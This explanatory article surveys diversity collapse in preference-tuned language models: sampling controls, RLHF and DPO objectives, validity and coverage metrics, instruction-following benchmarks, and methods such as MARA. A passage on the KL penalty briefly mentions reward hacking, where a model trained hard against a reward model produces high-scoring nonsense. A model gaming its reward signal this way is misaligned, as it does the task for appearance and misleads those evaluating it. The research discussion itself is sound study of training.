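# Following instructions and covering the valid replies in preference-tuned language models

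## What a request fixes and what it leaves open

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers first train it to predict very large amounts of existing writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give the kind of reply that people rate highly. This later training makes the model far easier to use and its replies more reliable, but it usually also makes the replies more alike, even when a request allows many different ones. Researchers call this mode collapse, diversity collapse or narrowing, and they disagree about how much of it is a loss.

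How much a model's replies should vary depends on the request. "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" has one correct answer, 77, and a model that gives it every time is working correctly. "Name a random city in the world" has thousands of acceptable answers, and the word "random" implies that asking again should usually produce a different city. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this request many times to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history.

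Valparaíso is a perfectly good answer. Someone who asks once has no reason to complain, and a grader who scores replies one at a time would give each full marks. The oddity appears only when someone compares many replies to the same request, which ordinary users and most benchmarks never do.

Most requests fall between the sum and the city. A request for a four-line poem about rain for a small child fixes the length, the subject and the reader, but leaves the wording open. From here on, a valid reply means one that meets everything the request states and everything its author evidently meant. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) points out that there can be thousands of valid replies or more when the task is writing stories, proposing scientific hypotheses or producing artificial training data. One reasonable reply may still be enough. But a reader may want to choose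 the best of several stories, and a scientist may want to test every plausible hypothesis, so a model serves them less well if some valid replies never appear.

### Replies as draws from a distribution

A language model produces a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the software draws a marker that ends the reply.

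The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. For any request x, a model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over all possible replies y. Asking the same question a hundred times draws a hundred samples from that distribution.

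Users and developers can adjust how a model draws tokens without retraining it. The most common control is temperature, a number t. The standard formula, which Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) give in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, raises each token's probability to the power 1/t, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 at t = 1, 3 to 1 at t = 2, and 81 to 1 at t = 0.5. As t approaches zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token. As t grows very large, all tokens in the vocabulary become almost equally likely, including those that make no sense in context.

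The other common control is a cutoff, which discards unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. None of these methods changes the model's ranking of tokens, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that no cutoff can keep both quality and breadth when good and bad tokens are mixed in that ranking.

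### How training shapes the distribution

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and ended with facts about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training as an assistant, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Much of the variety in the base model's output is of no use to someone who wanted an answer.

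Supervised fine-tuning is the usual next step. Developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to predict those replies, by the same method as before. According to Lambert, the accepted recipe when ChatGPT was released used about 10,000 examples, and about a million is now enough for a strong starting point. After this training, the model reliably treats a question as something to answer.

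Preference tuning then moves the model towards replies that people, or other models standing in for people, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose the better of two replies to the same request. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a numerical score. If two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a rater picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a two-point lead means about 88%. The language model then writes replies to a large set of requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts probability towards the replies that scored well. The reward model scores each reply separately, so this standard set-up does not measure whether everyone else received the same reply.

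A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained hard enough against it can end up producing high-scoring nonsense, such as repeated phrases, sudden changes of language, or confidently stated arithmetic with absurd results. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves too far from a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which they estimate by drawing replies from the model in training and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under that model to its probability under the reference model. A weight, β, scales the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

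The KL penalty protects variety only weakly, for two reasons. The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, so the penalty does nothing to restore any breadth that fine-tuning removed from the base model. The penalty is also asymmetric. It is large when the trained model gives replies that the reference model would hardly ever give, but comparatively small when the trained model abandons replies that the reference model gave often. Suppose the reference model spread its probability evenly over ten replies, and training moved all of it onto one. The divergence would be the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be 0.23, and any larger gain in average reward would outweigh it. On the reward scale above, raters would prefer a reply with a lead of 0.23 only about 56% of the time.

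Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or new replies generated during training. It trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies so that the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. The weight β has the same role as in RLHF.

Developers can train models on some tasks without using anyone's preferences. For the sum of primes, a few lines of code can check whether the final answer is 77 and award 1 or 0. For a programming task, the submitted program must pass a set of tests, and quite different programs can pass them. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has the model attempt each problem several times, shifts probability towards the attempts that succeeded, and returns to the same problems many times. Researchers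 often judge such models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty from this stage, since an automatic check is harder to fool than a reward model.

A released model has usually gone through several of these stages. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, was fine-tuned on worked reasoning, trained at length on problems with checked answers, fine-tuned again on filtered outputs, and finally trained on a mix of checked answers and preference scores. Several later models add a step that transfers the skills of specialist models to a single final one. Comparing a base model with its released version therefore shows how much variety was lost, but not at which stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) investigates this by following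 Olmo 3, a model family with public checkpoints from every stage, through three parallel lines of training.

### Validity, diversity and coverage

To argue about narrowing with numbers, one needs to separate how often a model's replies are good from how many of the good replies it gives. Banayeeanzade and colleagues offer a clean pair of definitions. Let V be the set of all valid replies to a request x, and |V| the number of them. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to that set:

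Val(p) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in V.

This is simply the chance that one sampled reply is valid. For diversity, set the invalid replies aside, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and compute their entropy, H = −Σ q ln q, where q stands for each rescaled probability in turn. Then

Div(p) = e^H / |V|.

The quantity e^H is an effective number of replies. It equals 5 when a model chooses evenly among five replies and is closer to 1 when the model strongly favors one of them. Dividing e^H by |V| gives Div, the effective share of valid replies that the model uses. Div equals 1 when all valid replies are equally likely, and it falls towards 1/|V| as the probability of one reply approaches 1.

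The entropy should cover only valid replies. Verine and colleagues observe that a diversity measure may give nearly random output a high score if it doesn't account for what good text looks like.

Take a request with exactly ten valid replies and two imaginary models. Model A gives a valid reply 99% of the time. Of that valid probability, 91% falls on a single favourite and 1% on each of the other nine. Its entropy is −(0.91 ln 0.91 + 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01), about 0.50, and e^0.50 is about 1.65, so Div is about 0.165. In effect the model has fewer than two replies. Model B is valid only 80% of the time but spreads that 80% evenly, 8% to each reply, and its Div is 1. The differences in use are large:

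| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Div | 0.165 | 1 |
| Chance that ten samples contain one particular reply, not A's favourite | about 9% | about 57% |
| Average number of different valid replies in ten samples | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| Average number of invalid replies in ten samples | 0.1 | 2 |

Model A fails once in a hundred tries and model B once in five, so model A is the better choice for someone who needs one dependable reply. Model B is better for someone who wants to see the range of possibilities and can easily recognise a bad reply. A user would need about 70 samples from model A, but only about nine from model B, to have an even chance of seeing one particular neglected reply. Both models are almost certain to produce at least one valid reply in ten attempts, so pass@10, which accepts any correct answer, does not distinguish them.

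Coverage, the broader idea behind Div, is how much of the valid set a model produces in practice over many samples. Another way to measure it, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues call recall, is the share of V that the model can still produce under a given sampling rule, however rarely. Without a cutoff, Models A and B both have a recall of 1, because each gives all ten replies some probability. The same holds for nearly any language model, since the usual way of computing token probabilities never yields an exact zero. Recall becomes informative once a cutoff is applied. If each reply is a single token, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only Model A's favourite reply, because that reply's overall probability is 0.99 × 0.91, just over 0.90. Model A's recall then drops from 1 to 0.1.

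Div cannot exceed the reachable share, and the two are equal only when the model is equally likely to give each valid reply it can reach. When the reachable share is high but Div is low, the model can give the other valid replies but hardly ever does. A low reachable share is a stricter limit, because drawing more samples under the same rule will never produce the discarded replies.

Both definitions simplify by treating a reply as either valid or not, although the quality of a story or a plan is a matter of degree. They also require knowing V, which is easy when the request is to name an American state but infeasible when it is to write a short story. For open-ended tasks, Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead used a language model as judge, which agreed with human labels about 81% of the time.

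Div also rests on the assumption that all valid replies are equally welcome, which suits a request for random cities but not every request. Someone who asks for answers typical of a country's voters wants each opinion to appear as often as voters hold it, not equally often. Sorensen and colleagues treat matching such a target distribution as a separate goal. In their experiments on that goal, they use "coverage" for the total probability on valid answers, which is called validity above.

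As a real counterpart to the ten-reply example, the same researchers wrote 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check. They drew 100 replies per task from each model at temperature 1 and counted the different valid ones, which they call the yield. The models came from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. Given only a description of the task, the instruction-tuned versions produced valid replies more than 70% of the time. But in 100 replies, the Gemma and Qwen models averaged only five or six different valid answers, and the Llama model averaged 24.

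Given only a description, the base models behaved nothing like model B. Fewer than 20% of their replies were valid, and their average yield was 5.8, against 11.7 for the instruction-tuned versions. Adding three worked examples to the description reversed the order, with the base models averaging 44.2 different valid answers and the instruction-tuned ones 20.7. The base models could already produce varied answers, but that variety became useful only once the prompt made clear what counted as an answer. Yield is a fairly crude count, since it treats any difference in spelling or wording as a new answer, and it suits short answers better than long ones.

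### Variation across samples, within a reply and between models

The word "diversity" also refers to several different observations, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the others. Everything above concerns variation across samples, which is how much the replies differ when the same model is given the same request many times.

A model can also offer several options inside one reply. Asked for ten cities, GPT-5.5 might list ten different ones but give the same ten every time, so its replies would not vary across samples. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares different ways of asking for stories, including one at a time and several at once. It tested models of many sizes from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and measured the entropy of features such as each story's setting. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones were less varied than the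 smaller ones under almost every way of asking. The exception was the Llama family when the prompt called for several stories at once, where variety stayed roughly constant as size increased. A model's ability to produce a good list is therefore weak evidence about what separate users will receive when each asks for a single story.

Val and Div each describe one model at a time, so neither measures how similar different models are to each other. Suppose two models each name only one city, however often they are asked. A person who consults both gets two answers if one always names Valparaíso and the other always names Nairobi, but gets the same answer twice if both always name Valparaíso. Banayeeanzade and colleagues review earlier research reporting sameness both within single models and across different ones. Sameness across models has wider social consequences, since many people now use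 a handful of models for ideas and drafts.

### Four views of narrowing

Comparing models A and B doesn't settle whether moving from a model like B to one like A gains more than it loses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* makes part of this question measurable by separating the variety lost because wrong answers disappeared from the variety lost among correct answers. The proportions depend on the task. The first two views below differ on which loss matters more, and the other two concern what a model should do when many replies are valid.

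- Narrowing mostly removes bad answers, so the variety that disappears is largely variety that nobody wanted.
- Narrowing is a defect of the training objective and the training data, which concentrate probability on a few valid replies even when the others are just as good.
- A single best reply, however highly people rate it on average, fails those who meant something different by the same words.
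- The right breadth depends on the request, so a model should give one answer to the sum and many to the city.

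## The view that narrowing mostly removes bad answers

The argument for putting reliability first starts from how people use these models. Someone who wants a recipe or a corrected formula usually asks once and reads one reply, so that reply needs to be right and do everything they asked. If training makes failures rarer but also reduces variety, most users gain, and much of the lost variety may have been failures anyway. The argument combines a claim about what users need with a factual claim about what training removes, and the two rest on different evidence.

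RLHF for general-purpose assistants has aimed to satisfy the user's intention from the beginning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to make OpenAI's GPT-3 act as its users intended, which meant following explicit instructions and meeting unstated expectations, such as not inventing facts. About 40 contractors supplied the training data by writing sample replies and ranking sets of four to nine model replies to the same prompt.

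The resulting models, called InstructGPT, gave much more useful individual replies. Contractors preferred the largest one to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the reply should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT's replies contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The new models also followed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often.

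The contractors had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author meant. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on the better reply about 73% of the time. About 57% of the requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing, where many replies could satisfy the same intention. Serving the user's intention is therefore a reason to make each reply valid, but it doesn't determine which valid reply to give.

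Reliability also has several parts, and no training method leads on all of them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT) and two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, PPO and DPO on safety, and PPO on combining brevity with initiative.

### How researchers measure instruction-following

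Many instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", have no clear standard of success. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) therefore tested only instructions that a short program can check. Their benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of instruction, including a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear a given number of times, and a ban on commas. Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one or more of these instructions.

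Even these checks can go wrong. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that produce the bold type will make an exact text match fail. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score checks the reply as it stands. The loose score checks eight versions of the reply, with the formatting marks, first line and last line each either kept or removed, and accepts the reply if any version passes. Removing the first line allows for openings like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also wrongly pass a reply that exceeded a word limit.

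A second choice is whether to count instructions or whole prompts. If a model obeys each of three instructions 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all three only 73% of the time. The whole-prompt score is closer to what a user experiences, since one missed instruction can make a reply unusable. Under strict scoring in November 2023, GPT-4 obeyed 84% of individual instructions but obeyed every instruction in only 77% of prompts.

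By 2025 many models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained too narrowly on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. They wrote 58 new constraints, such as using two statements for every question, and attached them to real user requests to make a 300-prompt benchmark called IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

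Scores have since risen, though unevenly. The highest on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3, which means it still fails about one test in six. In May, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that released IFBench, listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. Three Claude models from Anthropic scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one, Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broader index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggested that developers are concentrating on coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction-following.

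These results support one part of the reliability-first view, that getting a single reply fully right is still a problem. But a valid reply must do more than obey the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already gone through DPO and trained it further with automatic checks on constraints. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general reply quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to prioritize the rule over the recipe. The researchers suggest adding a preference-based reward to balance constraint-following with general quality.

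The benchmarks also barely measure variety. Only one of IFEval's 25 instruction types concerns it, by asking for two different responses within a single reply.

### The arithmetic of a single best reply

Suppose many users send the same short request but want four different kinds of reply, and the model cannot tell which kind each user wants. The table compares a model that always gives the most popular kind with one that gives each kind as often as users want it.

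| Kind of reply | Users who want it | Satisfied users, always A | Satisfied users, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 30.25% |
| B | 20% | 0% | 4% |
| C | 15% | 0% | 2.25% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Total | 100% | 55% | 37.5% |

The last column is each group's share squared, because a user who wants B, for example, has a 20% chance of getting it. Varying the reply satisfies an extra 7.25% of all users, who are in the three smaller groups, but fails an extra 24.75%, who are in the largest.

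When each user gets one reply and the model knows nothing else about them, no mix of replies satisfies more users than always giving A. If p is the share of users who want each kind of reply and q is the share of replies of that kind, the share of users satisfied is Σ pq. This is a weighted average of 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%, so it is at most 55%, and any variety lowers it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people ask only once. The model that always gives A fails the same 45% of users however many times they ask. With proportional sampling, a user who can recognise a suitable reply has a new chance of getting one with each attempt. Two attempts satisfy 57% of users in total, which is more than always giving A satisfies, and three satisfy 68%.

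The calculation also assumes that a reply can contain only one kind of answer. A reply that listed A, B and C would include what 90% of users want, though it would take longer to read and leave less room for each option. These drawbacks are minor for gift ideas or the causes of a war, but few people want three complete short stories when they asked for one.

### Many samples' worth of content in one reply

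Preference-tuned models tend to write longer replies. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) investigated whether the variety that training removes across samples reappears within individual replies, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 broader requests for information or advice, such as how to manage one's time. They mainly compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B.

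The researchers first found the usual narrowing, with the chat model's replies more alike than the base model's. They measured the similarity of two replies as the number of word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either. Average similarity between samples was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model on the controversial questions, and 0.11 and 0.34 on the broader ones. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the chat model's replies far more helpful, at 4.8 out of 5 against 2.2 on the controversial questions. The chat model's replies to those questions were also about eleven times as long.

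The researchers then looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. For each chat reply, they drew five replies to the same question from the base model. They measured how much of each base reply also appeared in the chat reply, using word overlap and a GPT-4 rating from 1 (entirely new information) to 5 (nothing new). GPT-4 also rated the helpfulness of each base reply. The base replies with the most new content tended to be the least helpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat reply already contained. If training had removed useful material, many base replies should have been both helpful and new.

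GPT-4 also sorted the replies to the controversial questions, which all have a yes-or-no form, into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base replies took one side, while most chat replies presented both, and the chat model was more consistent from one sample to the next. A reader might have to ask the base model several times to see both positions, but could find them in one chat reply. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move towards Overton pluralism, which means presenting several reasonable views in a single reply.

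Their second experiment tested whether the chat model's replies contained anything the base model could not have written. Before each new question, they gave the base model three example questions with answers, and they made these examples increasingly informative. The first set had answers written by people. Later sets used the chat model's answers, sometimes to questions similar to the new one. The most informative prompts also included a short summary of the chat model's answer to the new question.

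With those summaries, the base model's replies to the broader requests had a similarity of 0.33 to the chat model's, almost equal to the 0.34 among the chat model's own replies. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. In the same imitation test on Mistral 7B and its tuned version, more informative prompts also brought the base model's replies closer to the tuned model's.

This suggests that training mostly selected and combined things the base model could already produce. It is weaker evidence that nothing useful was lost. The summaries supplied much of the content, so the closest matches show that the base model can write such an answer, but not that it would have produced the same points on its own. And if the base model could produce every tuned reply, it may have been able to produce other good replies too.

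The search for missing content also has limits. The team drew only five samples, so a point that appears in one base reply out of ten has a 59% chance of appearing in none of them. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare points even less likely to appear. And they used GPT-4, itself a preference-tuned model, to determine what counted as helpful.

A stricter test would compare replies with the views people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for this. Coverage is the share of people's views that a reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that people hold. If people hold four views on a question, and a reply presents three of them plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. Lake and colleagues used base-model samples in place of people's views and note that their method cannot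 detect perspectives the base model lacks.

Later work supports part of their account. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, studied base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. Tuning made each token more predictable. When the Llama models wrote stories, the effective number of options for each token fell from about eight in the base version to about three in the tuned version.

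The base models' longer replies tended to be more predictable per token than their shorter ones, and training weakened or reversed that tendency in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Gemma's stories, the entropy of the whole reply rose by 29% even though the choice of each token narrowed. It fell by 64% for Llama's stories and also fell in every comparison outside story writing. Longer replies can therefore vary more overall, although entropy alone doesn't show whether a reply presents more than one point of view.

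Extra length cannot help when the reply has to be short. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for one sentence on the best or most promising solution to climate change. They used 64 wordings of the request and sampled 50 replies for each. To keep the base models' irrelevant text from counting as variety, they extracted only the relevant keywords and sorted them into 48 topics.

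Training still narrowed the range of answers. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in large tuned models as in small base models, while political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all became less common. Similarly, in answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlords' practices less so.

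These topics are relevant, so it's hard to describe their loss as the removal of bad answers. The wording of the prompt matters, though, because asking for the single "best" solution in one sentence encourages similar answers. Peter and colleagues did not test whether longer replies would have brought the missing topics back. Their results are compatible with those of Lake and colleagues if a tuned model presents several views in long replies but returns to the same few in short ones.

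*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls producing long, many-sided replies a practical challenge. It describes an earlier system that needed several community-specific models and another model to merge their answers.

### Variety among outputs that work

Some outputs, such as stories and computer programs, do not combine well into one long reply. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) defend the reliability-first view for these outputs in another way, by counting only the variety among those that meet a standard of quality.

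Each of their 108 programming tasks describes a form of input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and the model can write any function that processes it. The researchers drew 32 programs per task from each model. A program counts as valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differs. The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the quality and similarity of stories written for another 100 prompts.

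The main comparisons covered Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and the Tülu models built on them, at the base, supervised and preference-tuned stages. The preference-tuned models scored lowest on a standard measure of variety that ignores quality. When the measure also took quality into account, they scored higher than the base and supervised models for both programs and stories. Their advantage over supervised models in programming came mainly from reinforcement learning, since the gain from DPO was small enough to be due to chance.

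When the researchers looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates than the supervised ones. A preference-tuned model can still produce more distinct valid programs overall, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 32 attempts each, a supervised model writes 12 valid programs, 10 of them distinct, and a preference-tuned model writes 24, 14 of them distinct. About 42% of the tuned model's valid programs are repeats, compared with 17% of the supervised model's. Training has made the valid programs less varied, but the user still gets more distinct ones because the tuned model succeeds more often.

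The standard for programs is low, since a function that ignores its input and always returns zero would pass. The statistical comparisons use a version of the score that compares pairs of programs. Its published formula counts a working program and a failed one as different, so some failures can raise a model's score. The formula for stories avoids this by multiplying the two quality ratings.

The 22-task experiment by Banayeeanzade and colleagues supports the finding only for prompts without examples, since the base models did better when prompts included three worked examples. Shypula and colleagues included prompts with two examples, but they used the same simple ones for every programming task, which may have given the base models little information about what each task required.

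The number of samples matters too. In 32 attempts, a model that fails less often has a large advantage, because it wastes fewer of them. Someone generating many thousands of programs as training data can discard the failures automatically, so how soon the model starts to repeat itself matters more. Shypula and colleagues call for tests with larger samples to see whether some kinds of models run out of new programs sooner than others.

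## The view that the training objective and data select too few replies

When Shypula and colleagues counted only the programs that worked, preference-tuned models still produced more duplicates than supervised ones. Defenders of preference-tuned models can treat the duplicates as a minor drawback outweighed by fewer failures. Other researchers attribute the duplicates to the training target. They argue that the score developers maximise is highest when a model concentrates on a few of the good replies, and that the data behind the score favour the same few. If so, better optimisation would narrow the replies further, because it brings the model closer to that target.

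### The distribution that maximises the objective

For a single request, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives reply y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the reward. In RLHF, developers maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

One substitution is enough to find the best π. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

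where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R(y) and putting the result into J gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π*. This formula is older than the debate about narrowing, and DPO is built on it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used it to work out how varied a perfectly trained model would be. Dividing the optimum for one reply by the optimum for another cancels Z:

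π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β].

Suppose the reference model gives two replies the same probability, and the first has a reward 0.1 higher. On the RLHF reward scale, raters would barely distinguish the two, preferring the first about 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the first reply about 2.7 times as often as the second. At β = 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it exceeds 10⁴³ to 1. An error of 0.1 in the reward model would have the same effect as a real difference in quality.

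If the two replies have equal rewards, as when an automatic check awards 1 to every correct answer, the exponential term equals 1 and only the reference probabilities matter. With reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02, the optimum favours the first reply by 30 to 1, whatever β is.

Training turns near-indifference into near-certainty when rewards are unequal, but only preserves an existing imbalance when they are equal. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 60% and 2% to two valid replies with equal rewards, and the remaining 38% to wrong answers, which earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives a valid reply more than 99.99% of the time, with about 97% going to the common one and 3% to the rarer one. This stage of training has removed nearly all the wrong answers and left the diversity among valid replies unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this as a failure,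 because they require every high-reward reply to have a high probability.

A larger β exaggerates small reward gaps less, but it also leaves more probability on wrong answers. In the same example at β = 1, the optimal policy would still give a wrong answer about 18% of the time.

### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

If the reference model gives every reply some probability, then by the same formula π* does too, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a model with a KL penalty cannot collapse onto one reply or a few.

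The premise is correct, but a reply's probability can be above zero and still be too small to matter in practice. If the reference model gives ten valid replies equally often and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the rest, then at β = 0.01 the optimum gives that reply 99.96% of the probability and each of the others about 0.0045%. A user would need roughly 15,000 samples for an even chance of seeing a particular one of the other nine. Recall without a cutoff is still 1, but Div is barely above 0.1, and any ordinary top-p cutoff would remove all nine.

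The guarantee also concerns the optimum, and a model may be somewhere else when training stops.

### Reversing the direction of the penalty

The usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's replies. The forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's replies, so it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering", and *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes collapse to the reverse version on that basis. In its experiments on problems with checked answers, models trained with a reverse penalty converged on one style of solution, while those trained with a forward penalty kept several.

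GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook intuition about reverse and forward KL comes from cases where the distribution being fitted is too simple for its target. For example, a single bell curve cannot match a target with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. A flexible distribution, such as a language model, can reproduce both peaks with either objective.

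Changing the penalty in reinforcement learning also changes the target. With forward KL, the optimum becomes

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Replies with equal rewards have the same denominator, so reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.02 again give odds of 30 to 1. For unequal rewards, the table returns to the ten equally common replies, with one leading by 0.1.

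| β | Share of the leading reply, reverse KL | Share of the leading reply, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 91% |

The forward penalty leaves more variety than the other version at β = 0.01 but less at β = 0.1. The same β sets a different penalty strength in each version, so the columns are only roughly comparable. In both, though, the leading reply comes to dominate as β falls. At β = 0.01, the forward optimum is almost exactly as concentrated as the imaginary model A.

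The experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* are consistent with this. The optima under forward and reverse KL both preserve the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded solutions. If only one style survived under reverse KL, unequal rewards or the course of training probably caused this. A forward KL penalty may help in such cases because it keeps training the model on replies that the reference model would give.

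### Raising the reward of rare good replies

Under the ratio formula, two replies are equally likely when the reward of the rarer one is higher by β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. If those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.02, the ratio is 30 and its logarithm is about 3.4, so the rarer reply's reward must be about 0.34 higher at β = 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues built a training method on this, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled replies, it works as follows:

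1. Set a reward threshold for a good reply. This can be a fixed score when an automatic check supplies the reward, or an upper percentile of the batch when a reward model does.
2. Among the replies that reach the threshold, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of each reply y that reaches the threshold with R(z) + β ln[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].
4. Leave all other rewards alone, and train as usual.

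In the example, the common reply is the anchor and its reward stays at 1, while the rare reply's reward becomes 1.34. With these rewards, the formula for π* gives every good reply the same probability. The method needs no separate measure of how different two replies are.

In the simplest test, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs across a range of β values collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs ended up producing the two numbers about equally often, and their outputs were correct as often as before.

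The results on open-ended requests are weaker. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user messages with a reward model and counted distinct kinds of reply to a separate set of prompts. The starting model averaged 4.01. Ordinary training with the RLOO algorithm gave 3.88, and MARA gave 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward version stands out from RLOO. Ordinary training had barely reduced the count, so there was little collapse to repair. A measure of how much the replies differed in meaning hardly changed. MARA's replies scored better on a second reward model not used in training, at 1.45 and 1.60 against 1.28.

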